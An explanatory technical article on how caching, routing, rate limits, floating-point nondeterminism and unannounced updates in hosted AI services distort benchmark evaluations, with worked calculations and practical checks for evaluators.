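# How caching, rate limits and unannounced model updates distort evaluations run through hosted AI services

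## What happens between an evaluation request and a recorded answer

To evaluate a language model, evaluators give it a fixed set of questions and score its answers. Few evaluators run the model themselves. The strongest models are available only as hosted services, and many evaluators also use hosted versions of freely downloadable models because the hardware is expensive. The evaluator's software, called the harness, therefore sends each question over the internet to another company's machines and scores the text it receives.

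The company hosting the model can reuse earlier work, turn requests away when it is busy, or change its software, even when the evaluator's code stays the same. A platform effect is a difference in results caused by the hosting service rather than by the model or the test. If evaluators don't notice it, they will publish it as a property of the model.

### From the harness to the model and back

To run one question from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, the harness pastes the question and its four options into a prompt template, adds settings such as a maximum answer length, and sends the request. The evaluator can inspect all of this, but the choice of interface can still affect the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, notes that the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of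 AI agents, between its own interface and the OpenAI-style one that almost every service accepts.

The request may next reach a gateway, which forwards it to one of several providers. A provider is a company that runs the model, either its developer or another host. OpenRouter, a large gateway, by default picks a provider at random for each request, with weights that depend on recent price, speed and error rates and shift within minutes (*Provider Routing*). Two questions from the same benchmark can therefore go to different companies, or to different endpoints at one company. An endpoint is one model name served at one address by one provider. DeepInfra, for instance, offers Gemma 4 31B both at 8-bit precision and in a separate "turbo" version. A provider that does not support one of the evaluator's settings may still receive the request and ignore the setting. Evaluators can prevent most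 of this by naming a single endpoint, disabling fallbacks and requiring support for every setting.

Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four runs each, and found score differences for every model. In one case, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three effort levels, an error that no single answer would have revealed.

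The provider's rate limiter refuses requests above a set quota, usually with error code 429. The evaluator sees the refusal, but a carelessly written harness may record it as a wrong answer. A router then assigns each accepted request to one of many machines, a step the evaluator doesn't see. Successive requests probably run on different graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

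The service may also add its own text, called a system prompt, before the question. The evaluator often cannot read this text, which can affect scores even when it looks harmless. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied only the current date in the prompt, from 1 January to 31 December, and ran the small model Llama 3.1 8B on the knowledge test MMLU. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78% of its mean, larger than when the GPU model or numerical precision was changed in the same experiment.

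Safety filters can block a request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two models with the same capabilities, but only Fable has safety classifiers, and it tells developers to add handling for refusals. If an evaluation harness marks those refusals as wrong answers, the score reflects the filter as well as the model.

The inference server, the software that runs the model, then groups the request with those of other customers and generates the answer piece by piece. It may reuse stored computations from an earlier prompt that began the same way (a prefix cache). Some services also keep a response cache, which returns an old answer without running the model. The evaluator receives the text and can time its arrival, but cannot see which other requests shared the machine. Epoch AI received answers from several providers that were empty or cut off well short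 of the length limit it had set, a problem visible only to someone who reads the raw output. The harness extracts a letter from the text, compares it with the key, and records a 1 or a 0.

### What a model name refers to

Evaluators control which model answers a request mainly through the model name. Some names identify a snapshot, a version that the provider says is fixed. Others are aliases, which the provider may later point to a different snapshot. An evaluator cannot tell the two apart by spelling. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that `gpt-5.6` routes to `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists one undated name for that model under "Snapshots" and does not mark whether it is a snapshot or an alias.

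Gateways add their own model aliases. OpenRouter suggests its "latest" aliases for evaluation harnesses that should always use the newest model, but it warns that the model behind an alias can change at any time and recommends the concrete model name where reproducibility matters.

Even a snapshot does not fix the whole system. Anthropic commits to keeping the weights and configuration behind a model ID unchanged, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. It says such a change is the most likely cause if a stable ID starts to behave differently.

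### When the service changes between two tests

Suppose an evaluator tests model A on Monday and gets 80%. On Wednesday the provider lowers the maximum length of an answer, which is a silent update if the provider never discloses the new limit with a version and a date. On Friday the evaluator tests model B with the same provider and the same code and gets 75%, but some of B's longer answers are cut off before the final answer letter. The five-point gap combines the difference between the models with the effect of the shorter limit, in unknown proportions. The limit is a confound, meaning a factor that varies together with the thing being compared, so that its effect looks like the effect under study. Asking more questions would only measure the combined gap more precisely, whereas running A again on Friday would let the evaluator compare both models under the same limit.

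Here the platform effect shifts the average. Epoch AI saw the same kind of shift in its provider comparison, where it deliberately scored requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers. Providers that often refused requests for the model GLM-4.6 lost a substantial part of their score, regardless of how well the model could answer the questions.

A hosted service can make an evaluation's error bar too wide or too narrow. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) measured how consistently AI models attack one fixed system, over 400 runs. Claude's 100 runs, all within one seven-hour window, made 1,135 calls to Anthropic's service, and 91 of them (8.0%) returned an "overloaded" error. The study concludes that Claude's run-to-run spread mostly reflected Anthropic's capacity that day. It also found that its own code had never sent Anthropic the temperature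 setting, which controls randomness, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0 while the other models ran at the intended 0.3. A response cache can make an error bar too narrow, because five runs that receive the same stored answer appear to agree perfectly.

A platform effect may also change only latency or cost, without changing any answers. For example, a prefix cache can shorten the time to first token (the delay before the first piece of the answer arrives) when a prompt starts with the same text as one sent in an earlier run.

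### How a model draws its answer

Repeated runs differ even when nothing about the service changes, and much of that is by design. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token *i* in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At *T* = 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at *T* = 2 they are 62% and 38%. As *T* approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so servers implement temperature zero by always picking the highest-scoring token. At any higher temperature, the server picks a token at random according to these probabilities, and the resulting variation is sampling noise.

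A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at *T* = 1. In the example, the logprobs are −0.31 and −1.31. Logprobs carry more information than text because the chosen token can stay the same while its probability changes. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter return logprobs, typically for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

Evaluators are losing access to temperature and logprobs on the newest models. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove both from any request that uses reasoning, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic says to omit temperature, and some values return an error. With Claude Sonnet 5, OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, so a paper could state "temperature 0" in good faith about a run that never used it.

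### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. Anthropic warned in its 2025 documentation that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

Computers round these numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If the machine adds the small numbers first, 4 + 4 = 8 and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gave the explanation that later papers build on. One of its demonstrations adds eight numbers, whose true total is zero,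 in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

The order of additions can change between two identical requests because it depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, each core of the GPU can compute whole sums by itself. With a small one, cores would sit idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and adds the partial results at the end, which changes the order and the rounding. Batch size follows the load on the server, which depends on what other customers are doing at that moment. Another common explanation is that a GPU runs many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. He showed that this is mostly wrong for language models by repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and getting exactly the same result every time. Fixing the random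 seed does not help, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, because a seed controls the random draw and not the arithmetic.

Differences this small change which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the solo run changed nothing, and neither did batching at 32-bit precision, which keeps more digits than services normally use. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one change can alter the rest of an answer. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between solo and batched runs.

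He's team saw this in a large model too. They asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applied this to SGLang, an open-source inference server, with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also added a per-request seed, which makes answers repeatable above temperature zero. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates tokens the fast way and checks them against a deterministic recomputation. These methods help people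 who run their own server, but customers of a hosted service usually can neither control nor observe the batch, as *Instability Floors* (2026) notes.

### How large the background variation is

Responses with different wording often reach the same final answer, so scores vary much less than the text does. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated a test of tool use on three hosted endpoints at temperature zero. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the items ever switched between pass and fail, and the difference in score between two runs had a standard deviation of 0.28 to 1.1 percentage points.

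Long chains of reasoning can make the variation far larger. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9% at temperature zero. They changed the number and type of GPUs as well as the batch size, so a single stable endpoint would probably vary less. Rounding still matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it noticeably shifts token probabilities that lie between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly changes those near 0 or 1.

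Background variation differs between benchmarks, so an evaluator has to measure it on the benchmark and endpoint in question by sending the same questions several times in quick succession. Any claimed platform effect must exceed this variation. If the difference between two runs is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, a gap of two points or more between Monday and Friday would appear about one time in fourteen with no change in the service. Sampling noise increases the gap needed to show an effect. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

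## Finding and controlling the effects of caches

An evaluator who repeats the same questions in quick succession to measure background variation will often hit a cache, which stores work so that later requests can reuse it. Four kinds of cache matter for evaluations, and what each one stores determines which results it can distort.

| Cache | What it reuses | Accuracy | Variance | Latency | Cost |
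|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | Computations for the opening of a prompt | No consistent average change in tests, but single answers can flip | Small effect, which depends on earlier traffic | Usually lower | Lower, though some services charge extra for storing |
| Response cache | The finished answer to an identical request | Unchanged on average, unless the stored answer is out of date | Repeated samples become copies | Much lower | None for the reused answer |
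| Semantic cache | The finished answer to a similar request | Can fall, because the answer may belong to another question | Repeated samples become copies | Much lower | Little or none |
| Harness cache | Answers the evaluator saved earlier | Unchanged on average, unless the saved answer is out of date | Copies, if the lookup ignores the sample number | Nothing to measure | None for the reused answer |

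The harness cache's effects come from the evaluator's own setup, not the platform, but in the results they look just like the effects of a gateway's response cache.

### How a prefix cache works

As a model processes a prompt, it computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token at every layer. It uses them to draw on earlier text when processing later tokens. A server with a prefix cache saves the keys and values and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same tokens. It then processes only the rest of the prompt and generates a new answer. *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) gives the example of "Summarize the plot of Star Wars" and "Summarize the plot of Star Trek", which share their first five tokens.

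Hosted services require a much longer match. OpenAI turns prefix caching on by default, and for GPT-5.6 and later models, prompts must share an opening of at least 1,024 tokens. Every token in that opening must match, including any tool definitions. A short multiple-choice question rarely reaches that length, but an evaluation that puts worked examples, a document or tool descriptions before each question easily can.

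The model processes a prompt from left to right, so the keys and values for the opening cannot depend on anything that comes after it, as *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues. In exact arithmetic, reusing them would therefore leave the probability of every possible answer unchanged. But after a cache hit, a server might process 500 tokens in one pass instead of 10,500. This can change the rounding, and therefore the output when two options are almost equally likely, just as a different batch size can.

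### How often prefix reuse changes an answer

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) provides the cleanest measurement. It ran open models on two open-source inference servers, llama.cpp and vLLM, at temperature zero, and sent one request at a time, which rules out batch effects. With prefix reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token and logprob. With reuse on, 3.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 200 GSM8K problems at 16-bit precision differed from those computed without reuse. For quantised models, whose weights take up fewer bits, 41.5% to 48% of answers differed.

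Quantisation mainly increased the cache's effect on the logits, and hardly increased the number of near-ties. The cache typically changed the gap between the top two logits by 0.028 at 16 bits and by 0.16 at four bits. The study then ran the four-bit weights through the 16-bit software, and divergence fell back to about the 16-bit level. The cause was therefore mostly the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantised weights, so other servers may behave differently.

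Agents are more exposed to cache effects because one changed token in a tool call can change what the tool returns, and then the rest of the episode. In a tool-use test with about ten requests per episode, the cache changed the course of 37.4% of episodes at 16 bits and 82.5% at four bits.

Far fewer answers changed between right and wrong. This happened in 20 of 1,300 comparisons on the mathematics problems, 13 in favour of the cache and 7 against it. The net change in accuracy was +0.46 percentage points (95% interval −0.15 to +1.15). Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar result with three models on five sets of 200 GSM8K questions. The text differed on 34% to 47% of questions, but average accuracy changed by only −0.1, 0 and +0.9 points. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many or slightly more went from wrong to right. Verma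 did not isolate the cause inside the server, so batching may explain some of the changed text.

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) reported higher accuracy with a cache in 8 of 9 conditions. But its uncached condition reprocessed the entire text before every new token, whereas a normal server always keeps keys and values while it writes an answer. The study also stopped answers at 128 tokens, a limit that cut off 99% of GSM8K answers in Verma's test of a different model. The accuracy result is therefore weak evidence that reuse between requests shifts accuracy on a hosted service. The study also found that 32-bit arithmetic removed the token changes, which supports the rounding explanation. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared caches built token by token with caches built in a single pass, on 200 fixed openings of 1,025 to 5,080 tokens.

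All these experiments ran on the researchers' own servers. The closest evidence from a hosted service is in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). Gu, Li and colleagues repeatedly sent the same text to OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. Unusually fast responses, a sign of a cache hit, contained slightly different numbers, with differences of 0.00001 to 0.0001 per coordinate. Reusing cached computation probably changed the arithmetic there too, but the study doesn't show how many benchmark answers this would flip.

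For most evaluations, then, a working prefix cache adds noise and little or no bias. That noise can depend on what the server handled earlier. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, 31 of 80 agent episodes changed on a repeat run with this cache on, compared with 1 of 80 with it off. Every answer repeated exactly when the researchers restored the cache to a known state, but a customer of a hosted service usually cannot restore it.

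Software faults can do more damage. One user reported to the vLLM project that accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% when the prefix cache interacted with recomputation. In 2026, a fault in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

### Response caches and repeated samples

According to *Response Caching* (Thomas, 2026), OpenRouter introduced a response cache on 30 April 2026. The evaluator has to turn it on by adding a header to the request. OpenRouter then combines the request body, model name, API key and streaming mode into a lookup key. If the same lookup key recurs before the entry expires, OpenRouter returns the stored answer.

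Many harnesses draw ten samples by sending the same request ten times. All ten requests have the same cache key, so if the harness sends them one after another, it gets one new answer and nine copies. Cloudflare's gateway lets customers set the key themselves. If they give different questions the same key, those questions would get the same answer.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, the model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, and the evaluator takes 10 samples per question. Let *m* be the number of independent answers per question, each copied equally often. For *Q* questions with success probability *p*, the standard error of the average score and the chance of at least one success are:

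$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{Qm}}\qquad\qquad \text{pass@10}=1-(1-p)^m$$

| Independent answers per question | Standard error | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 points | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3.5 points | 75% |
| 1 | 5.0 points | 50% |

With nine copies per question, the expected average score is still 50%, so the average doesn't reveal the copying. But an evaluator who treats the 1,000 results as independent will report a standard error of 1.6 points when the true figure is 5. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true score only about half the time. Pass@10, the share of questions with at least one success in ten tries, falls from 99.9% to about 50%. Copies would also make an erratic model look reliable, because they raise the chance that all ten attempts succeed from 0.1% to 50%.

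A harness cache can cause the same error. Harnesses save answers to disk so that an evaluator can resume an interrupted run without paying for the same answers twice. If the harness looks up saved answers by question alone, every later sample of a question will be a copy of the first. The lookup key should also include the sample number, the endpoint, every setting and an identifier for the run. Without the run identifier, an evaluator who repeats a test to check for an unannounced update may get last month's answers from disk and conclude that the model hasn't changed.

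### Semantic caches and wrong answers

A semantic cache also reuses answers for prompts that are similar but not identical. It converts each new prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares this list with those of earlier prompts. If the closest earlier prompt is similar enough, the cache returns its stored answer. In *SemanticALLI* (2026), a cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90 answered 194 of 500 prompts from storage, although none was an exact repeat.

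The danger is a false hit, in which the cache returns the answer to what *MemBoost* (2026) calls "a different but similar-looking question". Benchmarks are prone to false hits because many of their questions share a template and differ only in a name or a number. For example, two algebra problems may have almost the same wording but different answers.

A cache's error rate depends on its design and the prompts. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested a cache that stores small programs for answering prompts with the same structure. On the simplest set of synthetic prompts, the cache answered more than 97% of requests, with about 2% wrong hits. When the wording varied more, it answered 84% and made more mistakes. Some newer designs let the operator limit errors, but several existing ones don't, according to *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave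 Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026).

Evaluators are probably more likely to encounter a semantic cache when testing a finished product or a company's internal gateway than when calling a model developer's API directly. To check for one, they can send pairs of questions that differ in one number and have different answers. If the reply to the second question answers the first one instead, and this also happens with other pairs, a semantic cache is a likely cause.

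### How the order of runs changes cost and speed

Suppose an evaluation makes 200 calls, each with the same 10,000-token opening and a different 500-token question. A cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, and storing it is free. Without caching, the evaluator pays for 200 × 10,500 = 2,100,000 input tokens. With caching, the first call costs the full price of 10,500 tokens, and each later call costs the equivalent of 1,500, with 500 for the question and 1,000 for the opening. The total is equivalent to 10,500 + 199 × 1,500 = 309,000 full-price tokens, which is 6.8 times less.

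Suppose the evaluator compares two settings, A and B, of the same model. If the evaluator sends all 200 calls for A at once, none of them finds a stored opening, and A's run is billed for 2,100,000 tokens. B's run, a few minutes later, is billed for only 300,000, a seventh as many, because A's calls have already stored the opening. If the evaluator had sent A's calls one at a time, every call after the first would have reused the opening, and the gap would have been only 3%. The gap would be large again if each question came with its own long document, because A's calls would be the first to send every document. One model's calls cannot lower the cost of a different model's calls in this way, because the stored keys and values fit only the model that computed them.

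For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price to store tokens in its cache and, depending on the model, 0.1 or 0.05 times to read them. Prompt layout affects whether cached tokens are reused, because in its default mode OpenAI looks for matches mainly at the ends of messages. A harness that puts the worked examples and the question in one user message would probably get no reuse and would pay the storage charge on every call. It could reuse the examples if they were in an initial developer message. Changing the reasoning effort can also alter OpenAI's hidden instructions at the start of the prompt and so prevent a match.

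Speed varies in the same way. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the average request took 0.29 seconds with prefix reuse and 0.87 without it. Verma measured speedups ranging from none, when identical prompts already shared a batch, to 8.3 times, when 40 queries reused an opening of about 3,000 tokens.

A repeated prompt doesn't always hit the cache. Song (2026), in *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that an opening of about 2,000 tokens was reused in 53% of the first 5 repeat calls and 83% of the first 30. Openings of about 4,000 tokens or more were reused every time. Song attributes the misses to the time a stored opening takes to spread across Anthropic's servers. OpenAI keeps its entries on individual machines, and traffic above 15 requests per minute can spill over to other machines. An evaluator who sends requests faster may therefore get fewer hits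 and a higher bill for the same test.

### When other customers or hidden defaults warm the cache

Evaluators can control the order of their own runs, but some services have shared a cache between users. Someone else's run could then speed up a test that was meant to run uncached. This is more likely with public benchmarks, because many people send the same questions in the same template.

Gu and colleagues checked 17 providers for caching in September and October 2024. To produce a cache miss, they sent a random prompt of 5,000 letters separated by spaces. To produce a hit, they sent another random prompt up to 25 times, then a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. They limited the answer to one token, so the total response time equalled the time to first token. They timed 250 hits and 250 misses in random order. To find out who shared a cache, they sent the repeated prompt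 and the one that followed it from the same account, from two users in one organisation, and from separate organisations or users.

Gu and colleagues compared the timings with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of attempted hits that finished within a given time, say 0.3 seconds, with the share of misses that did. The test statistic is the largest amount by which the first share exceeds the second at any time. They required a *p*-value below 10<sup>−8</sup>, with stricter thresholds where they ran several tests. With 250 timings of each kind, a gap of a little under 30 percentage points meets the 10<sup>−8</sup> threshold.

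| Result in 2024 | Providers |
|---|---|
| Cache shared across users | Azure (embedding model), DeepInfra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI (embedding model), Perplexity, Replicate |
| Cache shared only within an organisation | Anthropic, OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |
| No caching detected | Amazon Bedrock, Azure (GPT-4o mini), Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results, so the table does not describe their current services. Timing can also miss a working cache. The test found no difference in speed for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's own token counts showed that its cache was working.

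Gateways can cause customers to share caches again, because a gateway often forwards all its customers' requests through its own account with the provider, which then treats them as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, alternating cache hits and misses so that changes in server load would affect both equally. When two accounts called a provider directly, neither reused the other's stored prompts. Through OpenRouter's default mode, accounts shared caches at all three providers, although only 4.8% of requests at OpenAI showed sharing. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own provider key to OpenRouter.

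*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 28 widely used model names on OpenRouter. It found cache reuse between accounts for 12 of them and a clear negative result for one. Tests on 11 were inconclusive, and the other four were not tested. The test uses two accounts that the researchers control, and it distinguishes a cache that is not shared from one that isn't working. Account A sends a long random prompt, B sends the same prompt, A sends it again, and B sends an unrelated prompt. If the cache is shared, the service reports cached tokens for the second and third requests only. If the cache works but is not shared, it reports them only for the third. If it reports none for the third, the test cannot show whether the cache is shared.

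Caching can also happen without a request for it. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, Song found no reuse of plain text unless the request marked it for caching. But when requests contained 287 tool definitions, totalling about 93,000 tokens, the API reported about 106,000 cached tokens for every call after the first, even in the condition meant to have no caching. Adding explicit cache markers then saved only 18%, because caching had already made the tool definitions cheap. An agent evaluation that reports a cost "without caching" needs token counts to show that no caching occurred.

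### Checking a run for reuse

The harness should save the complete usage record for every call, because API formats count cached tokens differently. According to Doubleword, a host that supports both formats, OpenAI's prompt total includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's input total excludes them. An older OpenAI example lists 1,920 of a prompt's 2,006 tokens as `cached_tokens`. Anthropic's format would show the same prompt as 86 input tokens plus 1,920 read from the cache. An evaluator who compared the two totals directly would conclude that one prompt was about 23 times as long as the other.

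A cache may be in use even when the count of cached tokens is missing. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, vLLM left the field empty while its log showed that the cache was supplying 87% to 99% of prompt tokens. A positive count does not guarantee a faster response either, since OpenAI says that a request may qualify for the cached price without reusing stored computations. The harness should therefore also record the time to first token.

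Usage records can also reveal a response cache. When OpenRouter's *Response Caching* feature returns a stored answer, all billable usage counts are zero. Where such records are missing, the evaluator can compare answers. At a temperature above zero, two long answers to the same question should rarely match character for character. If two independent draws had a 98% chance of agreeing on each token, given the same preceding text, they would produce the same 300-token answer in only about one in 430 pairs. Several identical long answers to one question therefore strongly suggest that an answer was reused, especially if they arrived unusually fast. The check does not work on single-letter answers, where matches are normal, or at temperature zero, where even independent long answers often match.

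If the evaluator finds copies, they should disable the response cache, add the sample number to the harness's lookup key, and collect the missing samples. If that is impossible, they should count the copies as one answer when calculating the error bar and drop any pass@10 score.

### Running cold and warm tests

For accuracy, it is usually enough to give every configuration the same cache settings and check that the cached-token counts are similar. Latency and cost need separate results for cold and warm runs, because a cold run represents a user sending a long document for the first time, while a warm run represents a busy application sending the same instructions all day.

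The best way to get a cold run is through the provider's settings, because this leaves the prompt unchanged. For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI lets developers select "explicit" caching and choose which parts of a prompt to store. If they choose none, the request does not use the cache. Developers can also give each configuration its own cache key, so that one cannot warm the cache for another. Sun and colleagues tested a similar setting at an unnamed provider. Two customers reused each other's cached prompts in all five trials with the same key and in none of the five with different keys.

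For a warm run, the evaluator sends the shared opening repeatedly until the token counts show steady reuse, then starts measuring and excludes the earlier calls from the results. Pauses between calls matter because cache entries expire. By default, OpenAI currently keeps entries for at least 30 minutes after their last use. Entries for some older models may last up to 24 hours, so waiting an hour does not guarantee a cold start.

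Where no setting exists, the evaluator can put a random string at the start of each prompt, before the shared text, because a string at the end leaves the opening unchanged. The string has to include characters other than spaces, since Song found that adding a single space at the front did not prevent reuse. A random string will also bypass a response cache, but perhaps not a semantic cache, because a few odd characters barely change the meaning of a long prompt.

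The drawback is that the string becomes part of the model's input. *Dating the Model* found that changing only the date in a prompt shifted MMLU scores, and a random string could do the same, perhaps by different amounts for different models. The string also removes the caching discount. In the example above, the input bill would rise from 309,000 tokens to slightly more than 2,100,000, and OpenAI's storage charge could increase it by up to another 25%.

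Song used one random string per run, which prevents cache reuse between runs but still allows it within a run. If every request needs its own string, the evaluator can list the strings in advance and give each question the same one in every configuration. Running a subset of questions with and without the strings will show whether the strings change the score by more than the background variation.

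## Handling rate limits, retries and failed requests

After controlling for caching, an evaluator still needs an answer to every question. How a harness handles rate-limited requests can change a score by several points.

### How providers count requests and tokens

Most providers set several limits at once, and the first one the evaluator reaches applies. Suppose an account may send 60 requests and 120,000 tokens a minute. If each request uses 3,000 tokens, the token limit allows only 120,000 / 3,000 = 40 requests a minute.

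With a fixed window, the provider resets its usage count to zero at set times. Google resets the daily request quotas of its Gemini API at midnight Pacific time, so a customer can use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after. A rolling window prevents this by counting back from the present. Google measures spending this way, over the last ten minutes.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket, which refills continuously. The "tokens" in the name are permissions to send, not pieces of text. The bucket holds at most *B* permissions and gains *r* per second. If it holds *b* now and no requests arrive for Δ seconds, it will then hold

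$$\min(B,\; b+r\Delta)$$

A request uses up some number *c* of permissions, and the provider refuses it if fewer than *c* remain. With *r* = 1 and *B* = 60, a harness that has been idle can send 60 requests at once and then one per second. With *B* = 1, the provider would accept the first of those 60 and refuse the other 59. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, so a harness that averages 30 a minute can still get 429 errors if it sends them in bursts.

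Providers also differ in what they count toward a rate limit. Anthropic normally doesn't count tokens read from the prefix cache toward its input limit. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million input tokens in total. A run with a cold cache can therefore keep hitting the limit when a run of the same prompts with a warm cache would not.

OpenAI counts the larger of the request's estimated size and the customer's maximum answer length toward its token rate limit. Under a limit of 120,000 tokens a minute, a maximum of 30,000 tokens allows four requests a minute, even if the answers average 1,000 tokens. OpenAI suggests setting the maximum close to the expected length. In an evaluation, it is safer to run the test more slowly, because a low maximum can cut off answers to hard questions, which tend to be the longest. For reasoning models,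 the maximum also has to cover the hidden reasoning.

These limits apply to a whole organisation or project, so a colleague's unrelated job can use up the quota in the middle of a run. Some models also share a limit. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all draw on the same one, so an evaluator who tests two of them at the same time has less quota for each.

### Limits that change during a study

Rate limits depend on the account. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's Start tier allows 100,000 output tokens a minute and its Scale tier allows 800,000. If 500 questions each need 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the run takes at least 100 minutes on Start and 12.5 minutes on Scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all move customers to higher tiers automatically as they use or spend more, although AWS does not for the version of Anthropic's platform it hosts. A test repeated months later may therefore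 have fewer requests rejected only because the evaluator's account has moved to a higher tier.

Providers also limit how quickly traffic can grow. Anthropic's ramp limit is the organisation's highest recent usage per minute plus a fixed step, and it falls again after a quiet period. OpenAI can refuse fast-growing traffic even when it is within both the request and token limits. As a rule of thumb, it advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so reaching five million takes about an hour. Evaluations are especially likely to hit these limits because they often go from no traffic to hundreds of simultaneous requests. The refusals will then fall mostly on the first questions in the file.

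Some rate limits depend on other customers' traffic. On Google Cloud's standard pay-as-you-go service, a customer's spending over the past 30 days sets a threshold of tokens per minute. Requests below the threshold take priority over other customers' excess traffic, and requests above it get through when there is spare capacity. A 429 error there means that customers are competing for shared capacity, not that one has used up a quota. Google Cloud recommends its global endpoint, which reduces rejected requests by sending each request to the location with the most capacity. Different data centres may then answer different questions in the same benchmark.

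The right response to a 429 error depends on its cause. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists several billing problems that also produce a 429, and retrying will not fix any of them.

| Response | Cause | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| 429, request or token limit | Too much traffic for the account | Yes |
| 429 with `slow_down` (OpenAI) or `ramp_limit_exceeded` (Anthropic) | Traffic grew too quickly | Yes, if the harness then sends more slowly |
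| 429 on Google Cloud's standard pay-as-you-go | Competition for shared capacity | Usually |
| 429 with `credit_balance_exhausted` (OpenAI) | No prepaid credit left | No |
| 429 with `enforced_spend_limit_reached` (Anthropic) | Monthly spending cap reached | Only when the next month begins |
| 503 with `server_is_overloaded` (OpenAI) | The model is overloaded | Yes |

### Priority, standard, flex and batch service

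Many providers sell the same model at several levels of service. Google's *Priority inference* compares four of them:

| Service | Price | Response time | Under heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 75–100% above standard | Seconds | Excess requests drop to standard service |
| Standard | Full price | Seconds to minutes | Some requests may fail |
| Flex | Half price | Target of 1–15 minutes | Google may evict requests |
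| Batch | Half price | Up to 24 hours | Requests wait in a queue |

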